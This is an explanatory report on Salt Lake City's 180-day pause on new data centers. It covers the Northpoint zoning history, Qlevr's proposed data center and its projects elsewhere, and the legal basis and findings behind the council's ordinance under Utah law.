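# Salt Lake City's 180-day pause on new data centers

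## Northpoint and the zoning that allowed data centers there

On November 17, 2026, the Salt Lake City Council voted 6–0, with one member absent, to bar new data centers for 180 days. Qlevr LLC, a Florida development company, had applied for permits to build one beside homes in Northpoint, a partly rural neighborhood at the city's northwestern edge. According to *A big Utah city bans data centers* (Semerad, 2026), the ordinance removes data centers from the allowed uses in the city's manufacturing and business park districts, and city officials are to draft new rules before it expires. News reports call the measure a pause, a moratorium or a ban.

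A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. It may store company records, serve websites and video, or run artificial intelligence. Proposals for new data centers have multiplied because AI takes so much computation. An AI developer trains a large model on thousands of specialized chips at once, often for weeks, and then needs more chips to respond to users. The chips draw a great deal of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat. A data center therefore needs far more power than a warehouse of the same size, and it may also need a lot of water, depending on how it removes the heat.

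### How the city decides what may be built

Salt Lake City divides its land into zoning districts, each with a list of allowed uses and a set of building standards. Each listed use is either permitted or conditional. If a use is permitted, the owner only has to meet the written standards, and the city can't refuse the building on the grounds that the neighborhood would be better off without it. A conditional use needs case-by-case approval, but Utah law requires the city to approve it if reasonable conditions can mitigate the harms.

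The city has much more freedom when someone asks it to change the rules, as with a rezone, which moves land from one district to another. The planning commission, an appointed body, holds a hearing and gives its advice, and the council then decides by vote. The Salt Lake City Planning Commission's *Planning Commission Summary of Actions* (2026) records that on one evening in August the commission approved a conditional use by its own authority but could only recommend approval of a rezone elsewhere in the city.

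The council does not have to follow the advice it receives on a rezone. Eric Daems, a city planner, wrote in a staff report to the planning commission on land in Northpoint that the council may approve, deny or modify a rezone, and that no single standard limits it (Daems 2026, *Zoning Map & Master Plan Amendment*). A private owner who requests a rezone must also offer the public some benefit, and the council can write its terms into a development agreement, a contract between the city and the landowner on how the land may be developed. The mayor heads the administration, whose planners process applications, advise the commission and the council, and draft new zoning text when the council requests it.

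### Farmland, homes and warehouses

Northpoint lies between Salt Lake City's northern boundary and Salt Lake City International Airport, directly to the south. Interstate 215 forms its eastern edge, and wetlands of the Great Salt Lake lie to the west. The city's *Northpoint Small Area Plan* (2023) describes Salt Lake City's northwest as one of its largest growth areas and "quite possibly, the most difficult to develop", mainly for environmental reasons but also because of the airport and poor connections. A few dozen homes stand among the fields, many of them along 2200 West, according to a 2023 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, *Planning Northpoint area sparks heated debate about 'unique' area*. Most of the land was then zoned for agriculture or business parks.

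By then, warehouse construction had begun. Denise Payne, who lived just off 2200 West, told the council in February 2023 that the construction was harder to bear than the aircraft noise residents were used to. She said trucks shook the houses every day and the road had become too dangerous to walk or cycle on. *Northpoint Small Area Master Plan* (Tarbet, 2023), a council staff report, attributed a run of complaints about traffic on 2200 West to new development and to the unfinished state of 2900 West, a planned parallel road. Council members discussed a fund to help residents pay for construction damage to their homes.

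A brochure from JLL, the broker marketing the Scannell Logistics Campus, lists 15 planned buildings with a total of 5,984,242 square feet of floor space on 434 acres, all in the business park (BP) district. It gives a delivery date for only two of the buildings, late 2023. One of those two covers 1,111,970 square feet, or about 25 acres, and the section still available to rent had 48 loading docks and parking for 72 trailers.

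The other 13 buildings had no date, and in January 2026 Daems noted that part of the campus was still undeveloped. That left a good deal of open land in Northpoint already zoned BP. The broker, JLL, listed "Data Center Capable" among the site's advantages in a brochure with a 2022 copyright notice. The brochure's site plan also shows 2950 North, the street where Qlevr proposes to build.

### From the 2000 plan to the M-1A district

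The city's first small area plan for Northpoint, from April 2000, was meant to prevent conflicts between the airport, existing farming and future development. Twenty years later the council set aside $100,000 to update it, because builders had become much more interested in the area.

The update took more than three years, and the main dispute was over distribution warehouses, which city planners wanted to limit. In December 2022 the planning commission voted 7–2 to recommend the new plan, but only if the city dropped that limit and widened the buffer around wetlands from 200 feet to 300. Mayor Erin Mendenhall then wrote to the council asking it to keep the limit, arguing that Northpoint could otherwise become primarily a warehouse district. The Center for Biological Diversity and other environmental groups petitioned the city to scrap the plan altogether. More than 60 people spoke at the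 public hearing in March 2023, according to the Salt Lake City Council's web page on the process, *Northpoint Small Area Plan*.

Victoria Petro, the council member for the area, called business park zoning a relic that offered residents few opportunities, and hoped that light industrial zoning would bring better jobs. Terry Marasco of the Westside Coalition, a local nonprofit, disagreed. He thought business park zoning would let the city put more restrictions on the companies that came. The council sided with Petro and had the business park category replaced with light industrial on the plan's map of future land uses.

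The council adopted the plan on November 14, 2023. It allows for most of Northpoint to become industrial and sets aside no land for new housing. To protect existing residents, it requires new buildings to stand at least 65 feet from existing homes and limits each building's continuous frontage facing 2200 West to 400 feet, or 250 feet in areas where people live now. It also sets 300-foot buffers for wetlands and the Jordan River. Before adoption, planners changed "should be" to "shall be" after councilman Dan Dugan warned that soft language would give developers a loophole the city could not close later.

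Land already zoned BP kept that zoning after the plan removed BP from its future land use map, which left an opening for data centers. The plan is, by its own description, binding on rezones and redevelopment, but it also depends on the zoning code to put its design standards into effect, and the code still had a BP district with its own standards.

Along with the plan, the council requested two further steps, one of which was a new zoning district for Northpoint. Planners first called it M-3 and then M-1A, held two open houses in the spring of 2024, and brought it to the planning commission on June 12. The Salt Lake City Planning Division's *Northpoint Light Industrial (M-1A) Zoning District* (2024) explained to residents that creating the district would not rezone anybody's property. It would give owners an extra option, and those who did nothing would keep their existing zoning. The draft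 left out the plan's buffers for wetlands and canals, which the city meant to adopt separately.

M-1A's written rules are much stricter than BP's. Daems reports that they require greater setbacks, lower buildings and tighter environmental standards, including bird-friendly glass, dark-sky lighting, and native or water-wise planting. Buildings of 100,000 square feet or more need additional review. The smallest of the 15 buildings on the Scannell plan is 126,000 square feet, so all of them would have needed that review under M-1A. Because the land was zoned BP, the owner had little reason to opt in to M-1A.

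The second step was annexation. In 2023 more than half of Northpoint was unincorporated, so Salt Lake County made the land use rules there. The city had turned down an annexation petition that March because it wanted to deal with the whole area together. It annexed land along 2200 West in June 2025. In August the Salt Lake City Council announced the approval and said it had also set the land's zoning. According to a council notice, the state Lieutenant Governor's Office had approved the change, which made it official.

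The 2023 plan called for land that joined the city before a new district existed to be zoned agricultural. An 80-acre parcel of former farmland belonging to the Clark and Christine Ivory Foundation was zoned AG-2 when it joined, but the council asked planners to consider moving it to M-1A, the stricter district. In January 2026, Daems recommended the rezone on condition that the owner map the wetlands and keep them as open space. Residents and conservationists objected, and the planning commission advised the council against the rezone, as KSL's *Commission delivers blow to request to rezone 80 acres of land* reported.

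### Where the code allowed data centers

Before the pause, data centers were an allowed use in the city's manufacturing and BP districts. *Salt Lake City slips in last-minute proposal to temporarily ban data centers* (Davila, 2026) reports that the draft ordinance, which the council added to its agenda the day before the vote, named the same districts.

The M-1A district also allowed data centers as a permitted use on two conditions, according to Scholl (2026), *Data centers won't be allowed on Northpoint land under rezone pitch*, an article for the local development news site Building Salt Lake. A data center had to meet the city's water consumption guidelines and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of evaporating it. An applicant who met both conditions and the district's building standards would not have needed the council's consent.

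Neither Semerad nor Davila reports a cooling requirement for BP, the district that covers Qlevr's site. A data center there did have to stay within the city's limit of 200,000 gallons of water a day for nonresidential users, which applies in all zoning districts, according to a Salt Lake City Council agenda. If the closed-loop condition applied only in M-1A, the cooling rules were looser in the older BP district than in the one the city had designed to protect Northpoint. BP's rules on setbacks and building height were looser in either case.

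Mendenhall explained the pause by saying that the city's zoning had never accounted for data centers on the scale of recent proposals, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City passes 6-month pause on data centers, seeks future adjustments*. The point about scale is fair, but the city had given data centers some thought, since by August 2026 the M-1A rules named them and dealt with how they should be cooled. Still, the long debate over Northpoint's plan had been mostly about trucks, warehouses and wetlands, and data centers are not among the policy questions that Tarbet put to the council in 2023.

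### The 9.64-acre rezone

The M-1A rule came under scrutiny months before the Qlevr project became public, over a proposal to rezone three properties near 2200 West and 2670 North from AG-2 to M-1A. The proposal came from Dustin Kuttler of Lone Peak Lofts, which builds small industrial units. The properties total about 9.64 acres, roughly 1/45 the size of the Scannell campus. Salt Lake City Planning Division's *Zoning Map Amendment* (2026) describes two of them as irrigated pasture and the third as a house with farmland behind it.

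Kuttler told the council that he might put up a building of 20,000 to 30,000 square feet, divided into small units for local contractors, and sell the rest of the site. He was not planning a data center. Two large underground gas lines limited what anyone could build there. Neighbors had worried about industrial traffic on 2670 North, so his company bought the house on 2200 West, intending to demolish it and run an access road through the lot instead. He also offered trees and stone walls along the property lines, more screening than M-1A requires.

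None of this satisfied the planning commission, which took up the request on April 22 (Salt Lake City Planning Commission, *Planning Commission Agenda*, 2026) and advised the council to reject it. Aaron Barlow, a senior city planner, later told the council that the "central concern, or the only concern" had been that the district permitted data centers. The commission had reason to look beyond Kuttler's own plans, because a rezone stays with the land and a later owner could have built anything on the M-1A list.

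On August 25, Barlow pointed out that the council could approve the rezone with a stipulation that no data center be built on the site. Members unanimously backed the stipulation in a straw poll, an informal vote held before the formal one. Kuttler said he was "completely fine" with it. Petro praised him for attending to nearby residents, who in her view had fewer advocates than the lakeshore and its birds. The council then set a public hearing on the rezone for September 22 (Salt Lake City Council, 2026), and Scholl reported that the final vote could come as early as October 6.

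The ban was easy to obtain because Kuttler needed something from the council, while an owner who already had BP zoning did not. In June, two months before the straw poll, a San Francisco architect had applied for a permit to build a one-story data center at 2258 W. 2950 North, about three blocks up the road from Kuttler's pasture. Petro told KSL that city leaders had not noticed the project until shortly before the November vote.

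## The data center proposed at 2258 W. 2950 North

Most public information about the Northpoint project comes from two permit applications, one to the city and one to the state, and neither contains much detail. Qlevr has had to provide more detail about the data centers it wants to build in Charlestown, Indiana, and Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota. Those proposals are the best available guide to what it may plan for Salt Lake City.

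### The two applications

The June application is for a commercial building permit to construct a one-story data center costing at least $105 million, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A new data center could land right next door to homes* (2026). Qlevr's name does not appear on the application, which a San Francisco architect filed, presumably for a client. City officials have to approve the permit before construction can start.

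Qlevr applied under its own name to the Utah Division of Air Quality on September 30, KSL reported. The data center would run on grid power. Qlevr also plans emergency diesel generators and fuel tanks, and it needs a state permit to run the generators. Dungan Adams, an engineer at the division, told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had asked for more information and was waiting to review it. He knew nothing else about the proposal. The application still had to go through several reviews and a public comment period.

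The main link between the two applications is the address. The price is another, since Qlevr's Indiana project would also cost $105 million.

### The site and its owner

The site is an open lot with homes directly to the north and across 2200 West. Semerad describes it as near the fragile edge of the Great Salt Lake. County records list the owner as AC II 2691 North 2200 West, LLC. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, this is probably a holding company for that one piece of land, with another firm behind it. The other firm is hard to identify because the LLC is registered in Delaware, where the law lets owners stay anonymous.

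The lot appears to be part of the Scannell Logistics Campus, the warehouse development to its north and west. That would fit with the JLL brochure that advertised the campus as suitable for data centers. Neither Scannell Properties nor JLL answered the newspaper's questions about who owns the land. Qlevr is not the recorded owner and has not disclosed whether it has agreed to buy or lease the lot.

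### How the project went unnoticed

When The Salt Lake Tribune contacted Northpoint's council member, Victoria Petro, on November 6 about the $105 million building proposed next to her constituents' homes, she replied by text that she hadn't "heard about it yet". The city had received the building permit application about five months earlier.

The zoning probably explains most of this. It already allowed a data center on the site, so the application could stay with city staff without reaching the council's agenda. Semerad reports that one of the council's stated reasons for the pause was to make data center projects subject to public input, which suggests that the existing process offered little. The June application also didn't name the developer, Qlevr, which was first named in the state application more than three months later.

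Residents near Qlevr's other two sites learned of the plans much sooner. Neighbors in Charlestown got letters about the proposal, and the planning commission in Inver Grove Heights held a public hearing. Officials in both places concluded that the project met the existing rules, so they had little power to refuse it, but residents could question the plans and ask for conditions at the hearings. In Salt Lake City, many people first learned of the project from the newspaper in the week before the council's vote.

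Petro called the development "a thorn in my side" and complained to KSL that the developer had made little information available. She said it would be "heaping trauma upon trauma" on a neighborhood that already had to live with the warehouses. She added that many residents opposed the effects of unregulated data centers, not data centers themselves.

### Who Qlevr is

Qlevr has its headquarters in St. Petersburg, Florida. *Qlevr Data Centers*, from the industry directory Data Center Map, describes the company as a specialist in data center real estate, including property development, acquisitions and asset management. Because Qlevr is a property business, Northpoint's residents cannot tell from its role as developer whose computers would be in the building.

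It is also unclear who would fund the Utah data center. CBS News' *Inver Grove Heights officials approve 1-year moratorium on data centers* identified the developer of the Minnesota project as Fortress Investment Group, an investment firm. FOX 9's *Data center ban proposal paused by Inver Grove Heights City Council* called Qlevr the property owner, while MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (2026) called it the developer and mentioned a separate owner. Fortress may be that owner or an investor in the project, but the reports don't make this clear. Fortress has no reported connection to the Utah site.

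The plans are easier to compare. The Charlestown figures below come from the Louisville television station WDRB and Data Center Map's *QLevr Charlestown*. The Inver Grove Heights figures come from West St. Paul Reader's *Proposed Data Center for Inver Grove Heights* (2026).

| | Northpoint | Charlestown | Inver Grove Heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | One story, floor area not reported | 55,000 square feet | About 54,000 square feet |
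| Land | Open lot beside homes | 12 acres in an industrial park | 13.9 acres of industrial land beside an airport |
| Power | Not known | 3 MW | 3 MW at first, 5 MW later |
| Cost | At least $105 million | $105 million | No firm figure |
| Cooling | Not known | Closed-loop | Closed-loop |

The Salt Lake Tribune reports that both of the other projects could use up to 5 megawatts (MW), or 5,000 kilowatts, at full capacity. But the plan Charlestown approved is for a 3 MW center in a single building that can't expand.

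### Charlestown, Indiana

Qlevr proposed the Charlestown data center in May 2026, and the city's plan commission approved it 4-3 in July, to boos from the crowd. Residents had spoken for nearly 90 minutes, mostly about construction noise, the demand on utilities and the environment. WDRB reports that many of them did not believe the developer. One asked why anyone would build a data center next to a school. The commission held that the project met the legal requirements for the area.

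It did attach conditions. Qlevr has to complete an environmental study before construction starts, and Mayor Treva Hodges said the city would issue a stop-work order if a bulldozer arrived before the study was done. The company must also show that it won't put too much strain on the city's electric and water systems. Even with closed-loop cooling, operators may have to drain some of the water occasionally, and Qlevr has to test any cooling water before sending it to the city's wastewater plant. An earthen berm and a row of evergreens are to hide the building.

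The approval therefore did not mean that building could begin. Once it does, Qlevr expects construction to take 14 to 16 months.

Charlestown had been no better prepared than Salt Lake City. It had adopted a new comprehensive plan the year before and was updating its zoning rules when Qlevr arrived. Hodges told WDRB that only two of the roughly 600 residents who filled out a city survey had mentioned data centers. On the night it approved the project, the plan commission also agreed to discuss a moratorium at its next meeting.

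### Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota

Qlevr's Minnesota project led to a lawsuit. The company chose an industrial site in Inver Grove Heights, a suburb of Minneapolis and St. Paul, where the previous building had been demolished over the winter. It presented the data center as small and quiet. Qlevr estimated that the building would use as much electricity as 3,100 to 4,800 homes, and the company would pay for the new power infrastructure. The cooling system would take about 70,000 gallons of water to fill and very little after that. Salt Lake City lets a nonresidential user take nearly three times the initial amount every day.

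The backup generators would be the main source of noise. Qlevr planned to surround them with a 23-foot wall with sound-absorbing panels, which it claimed would reduce the noise to 45 decibels at the property line, below the nighttime limit of 50. These are the developer's figures for a building that doesn't exist yet, but they show what Qlevr was willing to offer a city that asked. Salt Lake City could ask for at least as much.

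The planning commission backed the project 6–3 on April 7. Several members clearly opposed it but had no legal grounds to reject it, according to West St. Paul Reader. By April 16, Qlevr was threatening to sue if the city stopped the project or passed a moratorium. It argued that state law protected its application because it had applied before any such vote, FOX 9 reported. The city council twice postponed a decision on the moratorium, the second time at a June 22 meeting that ended abruptly with residents shouting.

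Opponents also tried to slow the project by petitioning for a preliminary environmental review, which would determine whether the project needed a full environmental impact statement. Local resident Kari Lundberg organized the petition, which drew 712 signatures, more than the 100 the law required. On June 26 the council voted 3–2 for a one-year moratorium that covered Qlevr's project and unanimously postponed its decision on the site plan.

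Qlevr sued in July, alleging that it had followed the zoning code throughout and that the city had then "change[d] course at the eleventh hour". The company had earlier spoken of $150 million in damages. City officials said losing could cost $20 million or more, of which the city's insurance would cover only $1 million.

On September 14 the council exempted the project from the moratorium, after Qlevr's lawyers offered to drop the lawsuit without damages in return. Council member Tony Scales, who had voted for the moratorium in June, voted for the exemption. He told the meeting that if the city kept fighting, it and its residents would pay a lot of money and "it's still going to happen", MPR News reported. The exemption was not a building permit, and the council still had to consider the site plan, which it expected to do later that month. The moratorium stayed in force for every other data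 center.

Minnesota law governed that dispute, so its outcome doesn't determine what Salt Lake City may do. But the company Salt Lake City is dealing with has already sued one city over a moratorium and got what it wanted without having to win in court.

### What $105 million suggests about size

The Northpoint building could well be a near copy of the one in Charlestown, because the same company is behind both and the price is the same. It would then be a 3 MW data center of about 55,000 square feet, costing $35 million per megawatt. If Qlevr designed the building to grow to 5 MW, as in Minnesota, the cost at that capacity would be $21 million per megawatt. A reasonable estimate for Northpoint is therefore 3 to 5 MW.

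This estimate could be too low, because the June application gives $105 million as a minimum. The two prices also may not cover the same things. Data Center Map calls the Charlestown figure an "estimated investment", which may include the computers as well as the building. If the Utah figure covers construction alone, the same money would pay for a larger data center.

The Minnesota project is little help in checking the estimate. The directory Baxtel's *QLevr* lists the project's cost as more than $150 million, which would be at least $30 million per megawatt at 5 MW. At that rate, $105 million would pay for about 3.5 MW in Northpoint. But Qlevr also mentioned $150 million in damages, and the directory may have taken its figure from there.

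At 5 MW, the Northpoint data center would be much smaller than the average data center under construction in Utah. The seven being built will add 2,600 MW, or about 370 MW each, according to figures in the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026). But it would not be unusually small for the state, whose 48 operating data centers average about 5 MW when the ten largest are excluded.

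If the estimate is even roughly right, the project that prompted the pause is too small for Mayor Mendenhall's argument about the scale of recent proposals to apply. The complaint about its location does apply, because even a small data center needs backup generators, and these would be close to people's homes.

### What Qlevr has not said

Nobody outside the project has been able to say how much electricity or water the Northpoint data center would use. The city limits the building to 200,000 gallons of water a day, but it could use far less if Qlevr used closed-loop cooling again. In Minnesota, the developer compared the water use to that of a couple of homes, CBS News reported.

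The data center's customers are also unknown, as is whether it would run AI. In Charlestown, the developers told nearby residents that the data center there would not, according to a summary on the news aggregator Ground News, *Residents push back as developer shares more details about proposed data center*. Qlevr has given no such assurance about Northpoint. The Charlestown promise may mean little, since the conditions WDRB lists don't limit the kind of computing.

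The Charlestown project again gives a rough idea of what Salt Lake City would gain. It would open with eight to 12 full-time jobs. According to WDRB, an economic development report puts the eventual number at 20, with average pay of $76,266 a year. The wages are decent, but 20 jobs is very few for $105 million, and Petro had hoped that new zoning in Northpoint would bring better work to the area. The tax revenue could matter more. Hodges expected nearly $2 million in the first year from taxes on the building's equipment, with no local tax incentives for the developer. Utah taxes property under its own rules, so the figure for Salt Lake City could be quite different.

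Qlevr could clear up most of this, but it did not answer The Salt Lake Tribune's questions before the first article on November 11. On November 19, two days after the council's vote, Semerad reported that the newspaper still hadn't been able to reach the company.

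## The council's vote and the 180-day power it used

The Salt Lake City Council passed the pause six days after the first news report about the Northpoint data center. It could act that quickly because Utah law lets a city restrict building for up to 180 days without first consulting its planning commission, provided the council finds a strong enough public interest. No council member voted against the pause. It is less clear whether the council's reasons meet the legal test and whether one day's notice was fair to the people affected.

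### From the first report to the vote

The Salt Lake Tribune published its first article about the project on Wednesday, November 11. The council had no vote on the project itself, so it had to change the rules to have a say in data centers in Northpoint.

On the afternoon of Monday, November 16, the council added a draft ordinance to the agenda for the next day's meetings. Utah governments must finalize their agendas 24 hours before a meeting begins, and the council made the addition right at the deadline, according to Davila. Davila's article appeared at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, so a resident or landowner who learned of the ordinance from it had only that day to read the ordinance and contact a council member.

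Davila expected the council to suspend its usual rules so it could vote the same night. The pause went from draft to law in about a day, while a zoning change normally takes several meetings. The council's timetable for the 9.64-acre rezone, for example, left six weeks between its first discussion and the earliest possible vote, Scholl reported, and the planning commission had already considered the request in April.

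Salt Lake City Council's *Agenda* (2026) for an August meeting lists all seven council members. Six of them voted for the ordinance late on Tuesday, November 17, and one was absent. Semerad reports that the council held no public hearing. Stevens (2026) reported that same night, in *Salt Lake City approves temporary data center pause*, that the Northpoint project might still go ahead under the old zoning.

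The council had used the same kind of ordinance before. On March 24, according to Salt Lake City's *City Council Transmittal*, the council adopted temporary land use regulations that applied the city's daily water use limit to all nonresidential land and narrowed the exemptions for government. KSL reports that the council may have acted partly to block an immigration detention center on the west side. That process was also short. KSL's *Salt Lake City adopts emergency water ordinance that also complicates ICE facility* describes a brief informational meeting after a long closed session with several city attorneys. The council made the limit permanent in September.

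The data center pause was the second time in eight months that the council responded to an unwelcome west-side project with a temporary rule covering much more than that project. Members had also seen from the March measure that a temporary rule could lead to a permanent one.

### What the ordinance changes

The ordinance removes data centers from the zoning code's lists of allowed uses for the manufacturing and BP districts, so city staff have no basis for approving new applications there.

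The pause probably affects Northpoint's M-1A district, since the zoning code lists its uses with those of the manufacturing districts. If so, even a data center with closed-loop cooling can't get approval there during the pause. KSL says the measure covers all new data centers within city limits, which would be true if only the affected districts allowed them.

Neither Davila nor Semerad mentions a definition of a data center, a minimum size or an exemption for any type of project. This makes no difference for a building like the one Qlevr proposes, but it could matter to a hospital, bank or university that wants a large server room inside a building with another main purpose. Zoning codes usually treat such a room as part of the main use, so the pause probably doesn't apply to it, but that depends on how the city defines a data center.

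Data centers that are already running should be able to keep operating. Under Utah Code's *Municipal Land Use, Development, and Management Act*, the state law on city zoning, an owner can generally maintain a nonconforming use, meaning one that was legal before the rules changed and has continued since. Whether existing data centers can expand is less certain, because news reports describe a pause on "new" data centers, which might or might not include additions to existing ones.

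Clearfield, a smaller city north of Salt Lake City, has its own 180-day ordinance, which expressly covers physically expanding an existing data center and converting an existing building into one, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Clearfield City Council passes data center moratorium*. The rule on conversions would be relevant in Northpoint, which has many large warehouses. Salt Lake City's ordinance probably prevents conversions too, because the owner would still need the zoning to allow a data center in the building.

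The pause runs through mid-May, KSL reports. Counting 180 days from the vote gives Sunday, May 16, 2027. The limit in state law applies to the time the ordinance is in effect, so if it took effect some days after the vote, the last possible day would be later by the same number of days.

The council also gave city staff instructions for the permanent rules. They are to write development and zoning rules on the energy and water that data centers use, and to propose ways to reduce the effects of noise, heat, lighting "and any other issues identified". These instructions don't quite match the reasons that Davila and Semerad report for the pause:

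| Issue | Reported reason for the pause | Named in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Yes | No |
| Construction | Yes | No |
| Noise | Yes | Yes |
| Light | Yes | Yes |
| Heat | No | Yes |
| Water | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | Yes (residents' bills) | Yes (energy use) |
| Public input | Yes | No |

The council may also have been concerned about heavy metals and harm to wildlife. Rick Morris, a reader, lists both among its concerns in his letter to the editor, *Salt Lake City's six-month moratorium on data centers is a good start* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), which links to the ordinance.

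The instructions to staff don't mention air quality or public input, but staff can address anything missing under "any other issues". Air quality may have been left out because the state's Division of Air Quality already decides on permits for backup generators. The absence of public input is more surprising, because neighbors would have little more say than they had in June if the new rules set stricter standards but kept data centers as a permitted use.

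### How Section 10-20-504 works

A Utah city council must normally submit a proposed zoning change to the planning commission before adopting it. The commission must give notice, hold a public hearing, consider written objections and send the council a recommendation. The council then gives its own notice and votes at a public meeting.

The legislature has slightly loosened this procedure. Since September 15, 2026, a council may vote without waiting for the commission's recommendation if it decides the commission has had adequate time. The council must still submit the change to the commission first, so the new rule would not have let Salt Lake City act immediately.

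Section 10-20-504 lets a council pass a temporary land use regulation "without prior consideration of or recommendation from the planning commission". The council must either find a "compelling, countervailing public interest" or act because the area is "unregulated".

The second ground was a poor fit for Salt Lake City. The city's zoning specifically allowed data centers and set conditions on their water use and, in M-1A, their cooling, although Petro had spoken of unregulated data centers. By contrast, the northern Utah city of Logan's *Ordinance No. 26-12*, a temporary ban on data centers and their power plants under the same section, includes a finding that both are "currently unregulated" in Logan's ordinances. Even that finding may not be enough, because the section refers to an unregulated area, and an area with many rules can still have none for a particular use.

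A temporary regulation can cover all or any part of a city. If the council had limited the pause to Northpoint, a developer could have applied for a site in a BP district elsewhere. Covering whole districts also made the ordinance look less like a measure against one company.

The section allows a city to prohibit or regulate subdivision approvals, which divide land into lots, and the construction, reconstruction or alteration of any building. It doesn't mention changes of use on their own, whereas Salt Lake City's ordinance works by removing a use from a list. This probably matters little in practice, because even the owner of an empty warehouse would have to alter the building to bring in enough power and cooling for a data center.

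The section bars the council from using a temporary regulation to impose impact fees, which are payments toward the public facilities a new building will need, or any "other financial requirement". Salt Lake City would therefore need other legal authority to make data center developers pay for power lines or road repairs.

The council set the pause at 180 days, the maximum allowed. The same section lets a city stop development for 180 days on land that the state is studying as a possible highway route, and renew that ban up to twice if the state's Transportation Commission asks it to. The section provides no renewal for other temporary regulations, which suggests that the legislature meant 180 days to be their limit.

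### Whether the findings are strong enough

The act's definitions don't define "compelling, countervailing public interest." In ordinary English, the phrase means a serious public interest that outweighs opposing interests. Here, those include a landowner's interest in building what the zoning allows and the public's interest in the usual notice and hearing.

The council's main finding is that "a proposed data center would pose physical harms to nearby residents". The council lists worse air quality, significant effects from construction, noise pollution and light pollution. Preventing harm to neighbors is one of the basic purposes of zoning. The act lets cities legislate on air quality and on the effect of surrounding land uses, which they must balance against the owner's property interests.

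The word "would" is too strong. When the council voted, Qlevr had disclosed very little about the project. No public document gave the number of generators, their distance from the houses or the noise they would make. The council had good reason to worry about diesel engines beside homes, but it did not have enough information to know that this building would harm anyone's health.

If the finding about construction were the main reason for the pause, it would also be hard to explain why the council singled out data centers. Residents of Northpoint had complained for years about the trucks and shaking that came with new warehouses, and the pause still allows more of them to be built.

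The timing also weakens physical harm as a reason to act at once. If a data center in Northpoint took as long to build as the one Qlevr plans in Indiana, which is expected to take more than a year, it could not be running its generators by May 2027, with or without a pause. Without a pause, however, more developers could apply under the old rules during those six months, and the city would have their buildings for decades. The possibility of losing its power to set conditions on those buildings is a better reason for the city to act at once.

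Two Utah counties based their own pauses on this argument. Iron County found that applications filed under its current rules might lead to development that conflicts with the rules it was still planning. It also found a compelling, countervailing public interest in taking time to write those rules. Box Elder County used the same legal phrase and described its pause as a planning period for research and public participation, according to KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*.

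Salt Lake City's finding of physical harm sounds stronger than a county's claim that it needs time to write rules, but it is easier to disprove. A developer could answer it with measurements showing that its generators would be quiet and seldom used. But almost any city could say that it needs more time, and if that were always enough, the requirement of a compelling interest would mean very little.

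The council also reportedly wanted to protect the city's water and keep residents' electricity bills from rising. These concerns apply to the whole city, and they are needed to help justify the pause at industrial sites far from any home, where noise and light would bother few people. How much one data center would affect water or bills depends on its size and cooling, and the city already caps the water each one may use.

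The March water rule had firmer evidence behind it. Laura Briefer, the city's director of public utilities, could point to a record-low, early-melting snowpack and to forecasts that the creeks supplying at least half the city's water would run well below normal. Davila and Semerad report nothing comparable for data centers in November. But Section 10-20-504 doesn't require an emergency, and a council may have a compelling reason to prevent a problem before anyone can measure it.

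Neither article quotes the statutory phrase from Salt Lake City's ordinance. A council might meet the requirement without repeating the phrase, but using it, as the two counties did, leaves less to argue about. The city has a reasonable case that it met the requirement, because it made specific findings about harms that zoning is supposed to prevent and had a good reason to act before more applications came in. Its case would be stronger if it relied more on the need for new rules and less on predictions about a building it knew little about.

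### The reasons officials gave

Petro's main reason was Northpoint's experience with warehouses, which the city had approved before its zoning rules caught up. She did not want the same thing to happen with data centers. She described the industry as one "allowed to run free without the input of the neighbors". Her first priority was the interests of Northpoint residents, followed by those of the migratory birds on the Great Salt Lake's shores.

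Before the vote, she told KSL that policy was the best long-term protection, but that she would also use "any amount of soft power I have" to persuade those who could drop harmful plans to do so. Persuasion could be important if the pause turns out not to cover the project.

Chris Wharton, who represents Capitol Hill and the Avenues, near downtown, gave a reason that had little to do with Northpoint. He said the city needed its own ordinance because the moratorium Salt Lake County passed in September applied only to unincorporated land. That gap had existed for about two months, so the obvious trigger for the rush in November was the news about Qlevr.

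Mayor Erin Mendenhall called the measure "a healthy pause". She pointed to the scale of recent proposals and said data centers' water use was "tremendously in flux" because the industry was changing so fast. She wanted the city to study the question and make sure whatever it allowed was "reflective of our capacity". She thought other cities should review their zoning carefully too.

The speed of change is a good reason to review old rules, but it also makes new ones harder to write. A rule requiring a particular cooling system could be out of date in a few years, but a limit on a building's water use, like the one the city already has, would still work if the technology changed.

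Anthony Washburn of the Westside Coalition praised the council for acting. He referred to the project's "potential" to harm health and the environment in Northpoint, a more cautious claim than the one in the ordinance. In 2023, the coalition's Terry Marasco had defended business park zoning as the more restrictive option, but that zoning let Qlevr apply without asking the council for anything.

### The missing public hearing

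The council wanted the public to have a say on data center projects, and Petro complained that the industry had grown without hearing from neighbors. But the council passed the ordinance without a public hearing, on about a day's notice.

The council does not appear to have broken the law by skipping the hearing. Under the Utah Code, people must have a reasonable opportunity to comment at a public hearing, while a public meeting only has to be open to them. Ordinarily, the planning commission holds the hearing and the council needs only a public meeting. When a council bypasses the commission under Section 10-20-504, it also bypasses the required hearing.

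The best defense of the council's speed is that notice would have given developers time to apply. Northpoint still had open BP land. If the council had announced a ban and scheduled a hearing for four weeks later, as it did with the 9.64-acre rezone, anyone with a site and plans could have filed in the meantime. Acting quickly could not affect Qlevr's project, because the city already had its building permit application.

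This defense is weak because a city has another way to deal with late applications. Under Utah's pending ordinance rule, a city can apply a proposed rule to an application if the city formally began the rule change before the developer filed. Salt Lake City might have been able to start an ordinary zoning change, use the pending ordinance rule to hold off new applicants, and let the planning commission hold its hearing. The temporary ordinance was simpler and took effect sooner, but it was probably not the only option.

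Logan held a public hearing on its temporary ban, and its city council minutes record about nine people present when the meeting began. A hearing in Salt Lake City would probably have drawn many more, since over 60 people spoke on the Northpoint plan in 2023. Most of the neighbors might well have supported the pause, but they could still have told the council about the site and what they wanted staff to put in the new rules.

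A hearing would also have helped opponents of the pause. All landowners in the affected districts, including those with no connection to Qlevr, immediately lost a permitted use. They had little chance to tell the council about plans they had already paid for, or to ask it to exempt small projects. The act lists "fundamental fairness in land use regulation" as one of its purposes, and that applies to landowners as much as to neighbors.

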